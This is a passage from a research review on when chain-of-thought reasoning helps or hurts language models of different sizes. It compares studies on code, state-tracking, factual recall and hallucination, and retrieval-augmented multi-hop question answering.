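| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 |

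The same comment helped one 1.5B model and hurt another with the same architecture. It made no significant difference to either DeepSeek model, although they are slightly smaller. The instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5B model also lost 3.6 points on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and 2.6 points on problems from recent programming contests, though the second loss could be due to chance.

Ghoshal and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss to format failure. The comment increased the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's average output from 227 to 339 tokens. The share of outputs that hit the 512-token limit before completing a block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those failed. The pass rate for code that the model did finish also fell, from 66.7% to 52.3%. The researchers suggest that explanatory text competes with the code, but they did not test this by changing the explanations.

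The base model's gain probably has little to do with reasoning. With the step-by-step comment, its average output fell from 317 to 253 tokens, and it hit the limit less often. A comment that asked for type hints (labels for the kind of data each variable holds) instead of reasoning worked even better. On the half of HumanEval that the researchers kept for testing, the base model scored 4.9% with no comment, 15.9% with the step-by-step comment and 22.0% with the type-hint comment.

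The instruction-tuned model's drop in score also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the same 82 tasks, it scored 47.6% with no added comment, 34.1% when told to think step by step, and 48.8% when told to plan its solution before coding. Since asking for a plan did not lower the score, the results suggest that writing out steps does not harm a 1.5B model in general.

Jin and colleagues compared three pairs of larger models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and 480B, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed their average scores on six Python benchmarks as follows.

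| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6 | 44.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | −5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7 | 46.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | −0.7 |

These averages come from the paper's results for the individual benchmarks. The paper's own row of averages swaps the two figures for Qwen 7B and GPT-3.5, so its text counts them as losses too. With this corrected, the change from CoT prompting was more favorable for the smaller model in each pair, and the 480B model lost the most. The differences are small except in the Qwen3 models, whose scores on one benchmark of practical tasks fell from 31.8% to 14.2%.

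The researchers then gave both models in each pair the same plan, written by GPT-5-Mini, and looked at the 174 cases where only one of the two produced working code. The larger model succeeded in 117 of them. Nearly all of that advantage came from the GPT and Qwen2.5 pairs. Between the 30B and 480B models, the split was 20 to 21.

Jin and colleagues read the 174 failures and classed 107 as errors with data types or limits, such as reading past the end of a list. In another 37, the plan was sound but the code did not follow it, for instance by using a function without importing it, and 32 of those came from the smaller model. Another 22 had incomplete logic. Most of the failures are mistakes in carrying out a plan, which more factual knowledge would not fix.

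### Step accuracy and reliance on the chain

The losses on code show that models of similar size can respond very differently to the same instruction. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, looked for a better predictor than size, using a task where every correct step is known.

Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model reads a list of swaps and writes the contents of all four boxes after each one. If the list swaps boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3, the correct states are BACD and then BCAD. Xin would replace the first state with a wrong but possible one, such as CABD, and let the model continue. If the model then writes CBAD, it has followed the altered step, but if it writes BCAD, it has gone back to the original list and repaired the error.

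Xin tested 25 models on 1,800 such problems, with 2 to 24 swaps each. Step accuracy in the table is the share of unaltered chains that were correct up to the point where the replacement would go. The models listed are instruction-tuned unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Followed the altered step (%) | Right answer after 24 swaps, with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
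| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 53.3 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

Across all 25 models, the correlation between step accuracy and how often a model followed the altered step was 0.99. The 1.7B Qwen model and the 4B Gemma model were equally accurate and relied on their chains equally often. Llama 8B scored slightly lower on both measures, despite being the largest of the three.

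Parameter count still predicts step accuracy fairly well within a model family, but poorly between families. OLMo 2 7B scored 19.8% on step accuracy, below Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens and OLMo 2 on about 4 trillion, so training could explain much of the gap, although the two families differ in other ways. Even the two 1.7B models in the table, which are versions of the same model, were 40 points apart.

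Some of the correlation follows from the design of the test, because a model that can't work out the result of a swap will also fail to carry an altered state forward. To allow for this, Xin looked only at problems where a model's own steps had been right. On those problems, Qwen3 0.6B followed the altered step 43.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the 14B model. Among the 12 models with a step accuracy of at least 50%, reliance still rose with size. Parameter count therefore has some influence that step accuracy does not capture.

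The repair rate matters more to anyone worried about false steps. No model repaired more than 6% of the altered chains. When Qwen3 0.6B did not follow the wrong state, it usually wrote another wrong answer or an unreadable one. A wrong step therefore nearly always kept small and large models alike from reaching the right answer. This may not hold for ordinary word problems. Xin cites a study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models handled errors inserted into mathematical chains better. The reason may be that a model can recompute one wrong number from the question more easily than a whole sequence of swaps.

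The task also shows that models of every size can need a chain. Without one, even the 14B model did no better on problems with four or more swaps than random guessing, which is right 1 time in 24. With a chain, the instruction-tuned 1.7B model solved 44.7% of the 24-swap problems.

### Models under 1B

The benefit of CoT prompting may still have a lower limit somewhere around 1B parameters. Qwen3 0.6B and the two 1B models from the Gemma and Llama families did no better than guessing on problems with 24 swaps, with or without CoT prompting, so they gained nothing from it but also had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

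Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, compared direct answers and thinking mode in the Qwen3.5 family on six benchmarks of problems with diagrams or other images. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Direct (%) | Thinking (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.3 | 37.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59.9 | 60.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 68.7 | 75.2 | +6.5 |

The apparent threshold near 2B seems to come mainly from chains that never end. Tan and colleagues found that chains which finished on their own were accurate, but many others repeated themselves or ran out of tokens. Stopping the 0.8B model's chain at a fixed length and making it answer raised its average to 42.6%, above its direct score. Its direct answers also sometimes got stuck and averaged 7,000 tokens, so a similar limit might have helped them too.

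A direct answer in this study includes a concise solution, so the comparison is also between a long chain and a short one. Reading a diagram may be harder for a very small model than the reasoning that follows.

Unfinished chains also occur beyond the smallest models. Ariel and colleagues excluded one model from their thinking-mode tests because it hit a limit of 30,720 tokens on 83.4% of trial questions. The remaining eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family, averaged 84.6% on GSM8K in thinking mode and 95.5% with thinking off and an ordinary CoT prompt. Most of the shortfall came from models whose chains often hit the limit.

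### Choosing between a direct answer and a chain

CoT prompting helps on some questions and not on others, so a system could decide case by case whether to use it. Sprague and colleagues recommend using it selectively. The simplest way to do this is to use it only for mathematics and logic. Researchers have also tried to use a model's internal activity to decide.

Ghoshal and colleagues first trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell from this activity whether a prompt contained the step-by-step comment. The probes were over 90% accurate within the first few layers of all four of the smallest models, whether or not the comment helped. This is unsurprising because the two prompts contain different words, and it does not explain why the comment hurt one model.

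They then built a router, a small network that takes the model's activity from a single pass over the plain prompt and picks one of 11 comments or none. They trained it separately for each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. It significantly beat the step-by-step comment in only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. That was the instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5B model on HumanEval, where the router scored 53.7% and the step-by-step comment scored 34.1%. But always using the comment "As an expert Python programmer" scored 56.1%, so a developer would have done just as well by trying a few prompts on sample tasks.

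The router of Tan and colleagues decides after seeing some answers. It works in stages:

1. The model gives up to four direct answers. A probe estimates the chance that each is right, and the system adds up the estimates for matching answers. If one answer's total reaches 2, the system returns it.
2. Otherwise the model starts one long chain. A second probe checks it at intervals and stops it if the chance of a right answer falls below about 12%. If the chain finishes, its answer counts as one more vote.
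3. If the chain fails, the model gives up to four more direct answers, and the answer with the most support wins.

The 0.8B, 2B and 4B models averaged 50.3%, 66.7% and 77.0% with this method, better than with either mode alone. Much of the improvement came from voting, since taking the most common of eight direct answers gave averages of 49.3%, 66.1% and 73.6%. The router therefore improved on voting by only one point for the 0.8B model, though it used 21,000 tokens per problem instead of 51,000. It improved on voting by 3.4 points for the 4B model, whose long chains usually finished.

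## Factual questions: when reasoning recovers a fact and when it invents one

A model can calculate a sum from the numbers in the question, but it has to recall who won a tennis tournament from its parameters. A chain of thought adds no new evidence, so it can only help the model recall a fact it already stores or lead it to something false. To see which happens more often, researchers have compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off, which leaves its stored facts unchanged.

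### Gains and losses in the same model

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* compares five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, so the model answers directly. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer.

In the table, "right answers lost" is a percentage of the answers that were right without thinking, and "wrong answers corrected" is a percentage of those that were wrong. The net gain is in points, and the remaining columns are percentages of all questions.

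| Model | Right without thinking | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.32 | 5.38 | +6.9 | 21.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8 | 12.15 | 5.83 | +6.3 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.2 | 11.74 | 7.50 | +4.2 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.1 | 10.45 | 6.75 | +3.7 | 11.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.2 | 10.22 | 6.27 | +4.0 | 10.2 | 26.3 |

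Thinking helped the 1.7B model most, by 6.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the 32B model. But with thinking, the 1.7B model also got wrong 22% of the questions it had answered correctly without it, compared with 10% for the 32B model.

Both statements hold because the models started from such different scores. The 1.7B model got three quarters of the questions wrong without thinking, so correcting 16% of them added 12.3 points. Losing more than a fifth of its few right answers lowered its score by only 5.4 points. The 32B model corrected a larger share of its wrong answers and lost a smaller share of its right ones, but it had half as many wrong answers to correct and more than twice as many right ones to lose. If the 1.7B model had corrected and lost answers at the 32B model's rates, its net gain would have been about 17 points.

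Neither measure shows a threshold. Thinking produced a net gain at all five sizes. Each larger model lost a smaller share of its right answers and corrected a larger share of its wrong ones. The share of right answers lost fell most between 1.7B and 4B. If thinking does more harm than good for any Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, that model is probably smaller than 1.7B.

In one of the paper's examples of a loss, a model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

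The researchers call such losses "thinking-induced hallucination", but the table probably includes other failures. The judge used SimpleQA's three grades, but the researchers counted "not attempted" as wrong. An answer of "I'm not sure" after thinking would therefore count as a loss, although it contains no invented fact.

The researchers also read chains that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and often found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They suggest that thinking amplified the models' uncertainty. But they did not report how often these phrases appeared in chains that ended in right answers, so they may just be common in Qwen3's thinking.

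### How much of the loss could be chance

The researchers did not compare two runs in the same mode, so the losses include ordinary variation between runs.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that thinking has no effect, and that in each run a model has a 50% chance of being right on each of 22% of the questions and always gives the same answers to the rest. Then 5.5% of all answers would change from right to wrong between the two runs. That would be 22% of the 1.7B model's right answers and 9% of the 32B model's, close to the actual losses of 22% and 10%.

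Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the losses, including why they shrink as models get larger. It could not explain the net gains, because chance changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The evidence that thinking helps models recall facts is stronger than the evidence that it makes them lose access to facts.

Some losses are almost certainly real. To choose questions for a training experiment, the researchers sampled six answers per question with thinking on and six with it off. For the 4B model, they counted a question as harmed by thinking only if it had at least five fewer right answers with thinking on. A drop that large would occur by chance on only about 1 in 300 questions, even if the model was right half the time. The researchers selected 5,660 of 76,523 questions (7.4%) for this model, but these include questions that thinking helped, so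 losses this clear must affect fewer than 7.4% of questions.

If the losses depended mainly on the kind of question, a system could learn when to leave thinking off. The researchers trained a classifier to decide this from the question alone. Averaged over six factual benchmarks, the 4B model scored 21.5% with the classifier and 22.8% with thinking always on, while the 8B model scored 26.6% and 27.6%. These results are consistent with most losses being random, although a better classifier might have found a pattern.

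### Harder facts and mathematics

The researchers repeated the comparison on two more factual benchmarks, NQ-Open and PopQA, and on GSM8K math problems. The table gives the net gain from thinking, in points, and the percentage of right answers lost.

| Model | NQ-Open: gain | NQ-Open: lost | PopQA: gain | PopQA: lost | GSM8K: gain | GSM8K: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +4.1 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 27.4 | +14.9 | 2.5 |
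| Qwen3 4B | +3.4 | 18.7 | +2.0 | 18.1 | +7.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.3 | 21.0 | +2.5 | 20.6 | +5.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.1 | 17.6 | +1.7 | 17.5 | +3.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | +2.0 | 16.2 | +2.7 | 16.4 | +3.9 | 1.2 |

On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the 1.7B model gained nothing from thinking and the 32B model gained the most, so the smallest model's advantage on TriviaQA is not a general rule. Without thinking, the 1.7B model answered only 15% of PopQA questions correctly, and it may have stored too few of the remaining facts for thinking to recover many.

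Right answers were much safer in mathematics, which the researchers attribute to math problems stating their premises. The thinking and non-thinking modes may also have differed less on GSM8K. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models scored 74% to 92%, far above the median of 26% that Ariel and colleagues found when they forced models to answer at once. The Qwen3 models were probably still writing out their working, so the comparison is likely between a short chain of thought and a long one.

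### Stored facts and missing facts

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a way to tell these apart and applies it to 13 models using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to a missing name or date. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with thinking off. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's graded answers on either task were right.

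The researchers then asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right.

Larger models stored far more of the facts. Gemma 3 1B failed the storage test on 85% of them, and Gemma 3 27B on 23%. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98%, but without thinking they still failed to reliably recall a quarter to a third of the facts.

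With thinking turned on, models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test, and may have guessed or inferred some of these. Thinking also helped more with obscure facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most visited fifth.

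This likely explains part of the Qwen3 results. If larger models store more facts, more of their wrong answers are recall failures that thinking can fix, and thinking did correct a larger share of wrong answers in larger models. But none of the 13 models was from the Qwen family, so this explanation remains an inference.

It also fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that listing related facts in a chain can prime a model to recall the one it needs. They looked for a larger benefit on questions that need several steps and found no evidence of one.

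CoT prompting had a different effect on the Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, it made at least one of eight answers more likely to be right, but made it less likely that nearly all of them would be. The answers became more varied and less reliable, so someone who asks only once could be worse off with CoT prompting.

Models trained to think improved on both measures. The researchers suggest that thinking may need dedicated training before it reliably improves recall, but they caution that the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and data. GPT-4.1, which also was not specifically trained to think, improved slightly on both measures with CoT prompting.

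### Chains from a prompt and chains from training

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, found gains in factual accuracy even in very small models. They tested eight instruction-tuned models on six sets of factual questions, many of which need more than one fact. They also fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 chains of thought written by two larger reasoning models, keeping only chains that reached the right answer. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy over the six sets.

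| Model | Question alone (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Fine-tuned on chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 13.9 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10.8 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 22.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

CoT prompting raised the average for all eight models, though most of the gains were under two points. The six models below 10B gained on 28 of their 36 individual comparisons and lost on seven. One loss was on SimpleQA, where the 7B model fell from 7.0% to 6.2%. If chain-of-thought reasoning made small models invent facts more often than they recovered them, these averages should have fallen.

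The scoring may have favored the CoT prompt, which asked the model to put its answer in a box, while the direct prompt contained only the question. When a reply had no box, the scoring software took the last ten tokens of the reply as the answer. A reply that named the right person first and then added a sentence of background could have been marked wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages, which makes the smallest models look especially successful. They also fine-tuned the models on a second set of chains, written with access to the relevant links in a database of facts. This training improved the 0.5B model's SimpleQA score by 52%, but only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Its largest gain was on WebQSP, from 17.3% to 30.2%. The same training lowered the 7B model's average over the six datasets from 35.9% to 34.7%.

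Other reasoning models do worse on facts than the models they came from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared such pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and grouped them by training method. One group was trained only by distillation from a stronger model's chains. Another was trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, usually in mathematics or code. The third learned from example chains first and then from rewards. The table gives some of the results.

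| Comparison | Training | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek distillation | Chains only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and its DeepSeek distillation | Chains only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, base and finished model | Chains only | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
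| Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO-Qwen | Rewards only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| GLM-4 9B and GLM-4-Z1 9B | Both | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off and on | Both | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |

The distilled 8B Llama lost an average of 9.6 points across the two benchmarks, while the distilled 70B Llama lost 2.0. This suggests that distillation reduces factual accuracy more in small models, but the two starting models came from different Llama releases, and one pair of sizes can't establish a trend. The 9B GLM model improved on both benchmarks, so turning a small model into a reasoning model doesn't always reduce its factual accuracy.

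Most of these comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning. Distillation changes a model's parameters, so the distilled Llama may have lost access to some facts during training, before it generated any chain. Training could also have made it more likely to guess. Separating the effect of training from that of reasoning would require testing the distilled model both with and without its chain.

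Only the Qwen3 32B comparison keeps the parameters fixed, and there thinking helped. Its TriviaQA scores also match those in the Qwen3 transition table almost exactly. For Qwen3 14B, a comparison with the base model would make thinking look slightly harmful, because the finished model's average over the two benchmarks was 0.4 points lower. But turning thinking on in the finished model raised its TriviaQA score by 3.7 points.

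Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models without controlling for the training data, the amount of training or its settings. The subject of the training chains could also help explain why chains improved factual accuracy in one study and reduced it in the other. Zhang and colleagues used chains about factual questions, whereas developers train most reasoning models mainly on formal tasks such as mathematics and code.

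Some of the losses were also format failures. When asked for a line of dialogue from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 14.7% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, or about 10% of all questions. In another 4.3% of the wrong answers, the final answer did not match the chain. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, they would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

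The training methods also had different effects on confidence. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, treated the share that agreed as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was larger in Qwen3 14B (0.183) than in its base model (0.110), but it fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in the 32B GLM model, which had both kinds of training. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that chains of thought made 8B models more confident even when they were wrong.

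Yao and colleagues then tested whether a probe of a model's internal activity could predict if the model would answer correctly. But nearly all the probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so the probe results may be a copying error and are best left aside.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Thinking can also cause errors when the model has all the information it needs. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) placed models in small simulated worlds and asked them questions whose answers software could check exactly. One kind of world was a grid of rooms with doors, fire and floods. Some questions were about what was visible in a room, and others were about what would happen next, such as which tiles would still be passable after the water spread.

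The researchers tested two large Anthropic models with and without thinking. Thinking reduced errors about what was visible, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But errors about causes and consequences rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The researchers suggest that a longer chain gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, though they did not test this explanation.

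The effect did not appear in the other two settings. In chess, thinking cut Sonnet's overall error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% and Opus's from 33.3% to 24.7%, and both made slightly fewer errors about the consequences of moves. On questions about long records of computer commands, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest setting, and it improved on every type of question. The causal questions in the grid world came from only nine levels, so a few unusual levels could have produced a difference of four or five points.

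Liu and colleagues count any false statement about the simulated world as a hallucination. Under the narrower definition used here, a wrong prediction about a flood is a reasoning error, because the model misapplied rules it already had. Their result is still evidence against a simple size threshold, since thinking made two of the strongest models of early 2026 worse at one kind of task. But it is weak evidence on whether thinking makes a model invent facts about the real world.

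### Questions that a model should decline

Every question in TriviaQA has an answer, so a guess can only help a model's score. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead asked models about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms into new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that describes one of these things as real must be making it up.

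Jung and Gonen asked directly whether each invented term or name existed, and also what it meant, when it began and where it happened. The table averages their results over two sets of about 1,000 terms and names each.

| Model | False answers when asked if it exists (%) | False answers to the other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 10.4 |
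| Qwen3 14B | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.9 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 12.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 3.2 | 46.4 |

The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and the distilled DeepSeek model, gave far more false answers than most of the others when the question assumed that an invented thing was real. GPT-OSS usually recognized that a name was invented when asked whether it existed, but often supplied a date or place for it when the question assumed it did. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more in this situation. However, the comparison again involves different models with different training, and Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, did worst of all.

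GPT-OSS gave false answers less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question. Part of the improvement may come from missing data, because the researchers counted only replies that reached a final answer, and chains at medium effort often hit the length limit first. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that every extra reasoning step adds invented facts.

Larger models were not reliably better here either. In the Qwen3 series, false answers became less common up to 14B, then rose sharply at 32B to about the same level as at 1.7B. Llama 70B also did worse than Llama 8B on questions that assumed the named thing existed. A model that knows more may be better able to write something plausible about an unfamiliar name, but the study did not test the cause.

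Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B owed some of their low hallucination rates to general caution, since they also declined relatively often when Jung and Gonen asked about common, real things. Of 64 replies that declined to describe an invented thing, 11 still contained some other false claim. For example, Qwen3 8B correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash" but then made up a related incident near Atlanta.

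Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning can interfere with declining to answer. Some of their questions about computer records could not be answered from the text, so the correct response was to say so. On the set containing these questions, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but it did best at high effort. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the test as a whole.

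### Why the studies disagree

When a model is allowed to decline, a higher accuracy score can come with more false answers. Suppose a small model declines 20 out of 100 questions about real things. With thinking on, it guesses at those 20 and gets 5 right. Its accuracy rises by 5 points, but it also gives 15 more false answers. If the 20 questions were about invented things, guessing would produce 20 false answers and no correct ones. A reasoning model could therefore improve on TriviaQA and still do badly on PHANTOMBENCH.

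The Qwen3 transition table puts declined and false answers in the same column, so some of the answers that went from wrong to right may be lucky guesses by a model that would otherwise have said it didn't know. The recovery of stored facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is harder to explain by guessing, since a model had to get four different questions about each fact mostly right.

Stored knowledge matters most for the smallest models. When a 1B model lacks 85% of the facts in a test, a chain of thought can recover little, and the model must either decline or guess. PHANTOMBENCH is relevant here because models treated rare real things much as they treated invented ones. Across models and question types, the rates of declining questions about rare and invented things had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common and invented things.

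Training affects both recall and the willingness to guess, so comparisons between a reasoning model and its base can favor either one. None of these studies both sampled the same model repeatedly, with and without reasoning, and counted false answers separately from declined ones. A test that did so for models under 10B parameters would also need to include common facts, obscure facts and invented names, because a chain of thought may improve answers about common facts and worsen answers about invented names.

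## Grounding the steps in retrieved text

A small model cannot recover a fact it lacks by reasoning for longer, but it can use the fact if a retrieval system fetches a document containing it and adds that document to the prompt. Retrieval raises accuracy on factual questions at almost every model size researchers have tried, but written reasoning can still introduce errors.

### Why one search is often not enough

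One-step retrieval searches once, using the question as the query, and the model answers from the results. The search program, called the retriever, ranks texts by the words they share with the query or by similarity of meaning. This works well when the text containing the answer resembles the question.

Multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one document, often don't meet that condition. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) give the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Wikipedia page about Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, does not mention the country. The manufacturer is Mack Rides, a German company, but a page about Mack Rides shares little wording with the question. The second search therefore depends on the result of the first.

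In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) measured how often retrievers miss such facts. They gave each retriever up to 25 statements per question and specified how many to select. The best retriever had an accuracy of 47%. It missed at least one necessary statement for nearly 85% of 340 questions, and when it did, the language model, Flan-T5, answered 19% correctly. When the retriever missed nothing, Flan-T5 still answered only 34% correctly, so missed statements don't explain all of its wrong answers.

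### Searching with each new sentence

Trivedi and colleagues' method, IRCoT, uses the chain of thought to decide what to search for next:

1. The retriever searches with the question and returns a few paragraphs.
2. The model reads the question, the paragraphs and any earlier sentences of its chain, then writes the next sentence.
3. The retriever searches with that sentence and adds the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs.
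4. The model and the retriever repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps.
5. The model receives the question and the collected paragraphs in a new prompt and answers from scratch.

In the roller-coaster example, the model first writes that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. Using that sentence as a search query can retrieve text about the company, which lets the model write that Mack Rides is German and answer "Germany".

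The researchers tested a GPT-3 model that they list as 175B and Flan-T5 models from 0.2B to 11B. They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalizes extra words. Compared with one-step retrieval, IRCoT raised the 11B model's F1 by 2.5 to 15.3 points on four datasets. It raised GPT-3's F1 by 7.1 to 13.2 points on three of them and did not help on the fourth, possibly because GPT-3 could already produce many of the facts without retrieval.

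Trivedi and colleagues also read the 175B model's chains for 40 questions from each dataset, and counted a chain as flawed if any sentence before the answer was false. Flawed chains were most common without retrieval and least common with IRCoT. IRCoT produced 50% fewer flawed chains than one-step retrieval on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-hop questions. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 40 questions.

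One example in the IRCoT paper shows how a model can fail without retrieval or with only one retrieval step. The question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the pope who wrote the encyclical *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. Without retrieval, the model named the wrong pope. With one-step retrieval, it correctly named John XXIII but wrote that he died in Rome instead of Vatican City, which led to the wrong date. With IRCoT, it got the pope, the city and the date right.

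These error counts come only from the 175B model, so they don't show whether IRCoT reduces hallucination in small models' chains. For the smaller models, the study reports how many of the needed paragraphs they found and how well they answered. Even the 0.2B model found more of the needed paragraphs with IRCoT than with one-step retrieval, but its answers did not improve. With models of 0.7B and larger, the answers improved too. The 3B model with IRCoT beat the 175B model with one-step retrieval on all three datasets in this comparison.

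### Searching with a chain and answering without one

In an appendix, Trivedi and colleagues compare direct and CoT prompting for the final answer. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA.

| Paragraphs supplied | 11B, direct | 11B, CoT | Difference | 175B, direct | 175B, CoT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.9 | −2.4 | 41.0 | 47.5 | +6.5 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.7 | 43.1 | −6.6 | 50.7 | 53.6 | +2.9 |
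| IRCoT | 59.1 | 52.0 | −7.1 | 60.6 | 60.7 | +0.1 |

Retrieval greatly improved both models. The 11B model's best score was 22 points below the 175B model's without retrieval, but less than 2 points below with IRCoT. However, CoT answering lowered the 11B model's score in all three rows. With IRCoT's paragraphs, it also lowered that model's scores on the other three datasets by 5.9 to 11.4 points, while raising the 175B model's by 0.5 to 4.5.

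The 11B model's loss from CoT answering on HotpotQA grew from 2.4 to 7.1 points, or from 9% to 12% of the direct score, when it was given paragraphs containing the facts. The loss should have shrunk if a lack of facts was the main cause. The model may have misread the paragraphs or reasoned badly from them.

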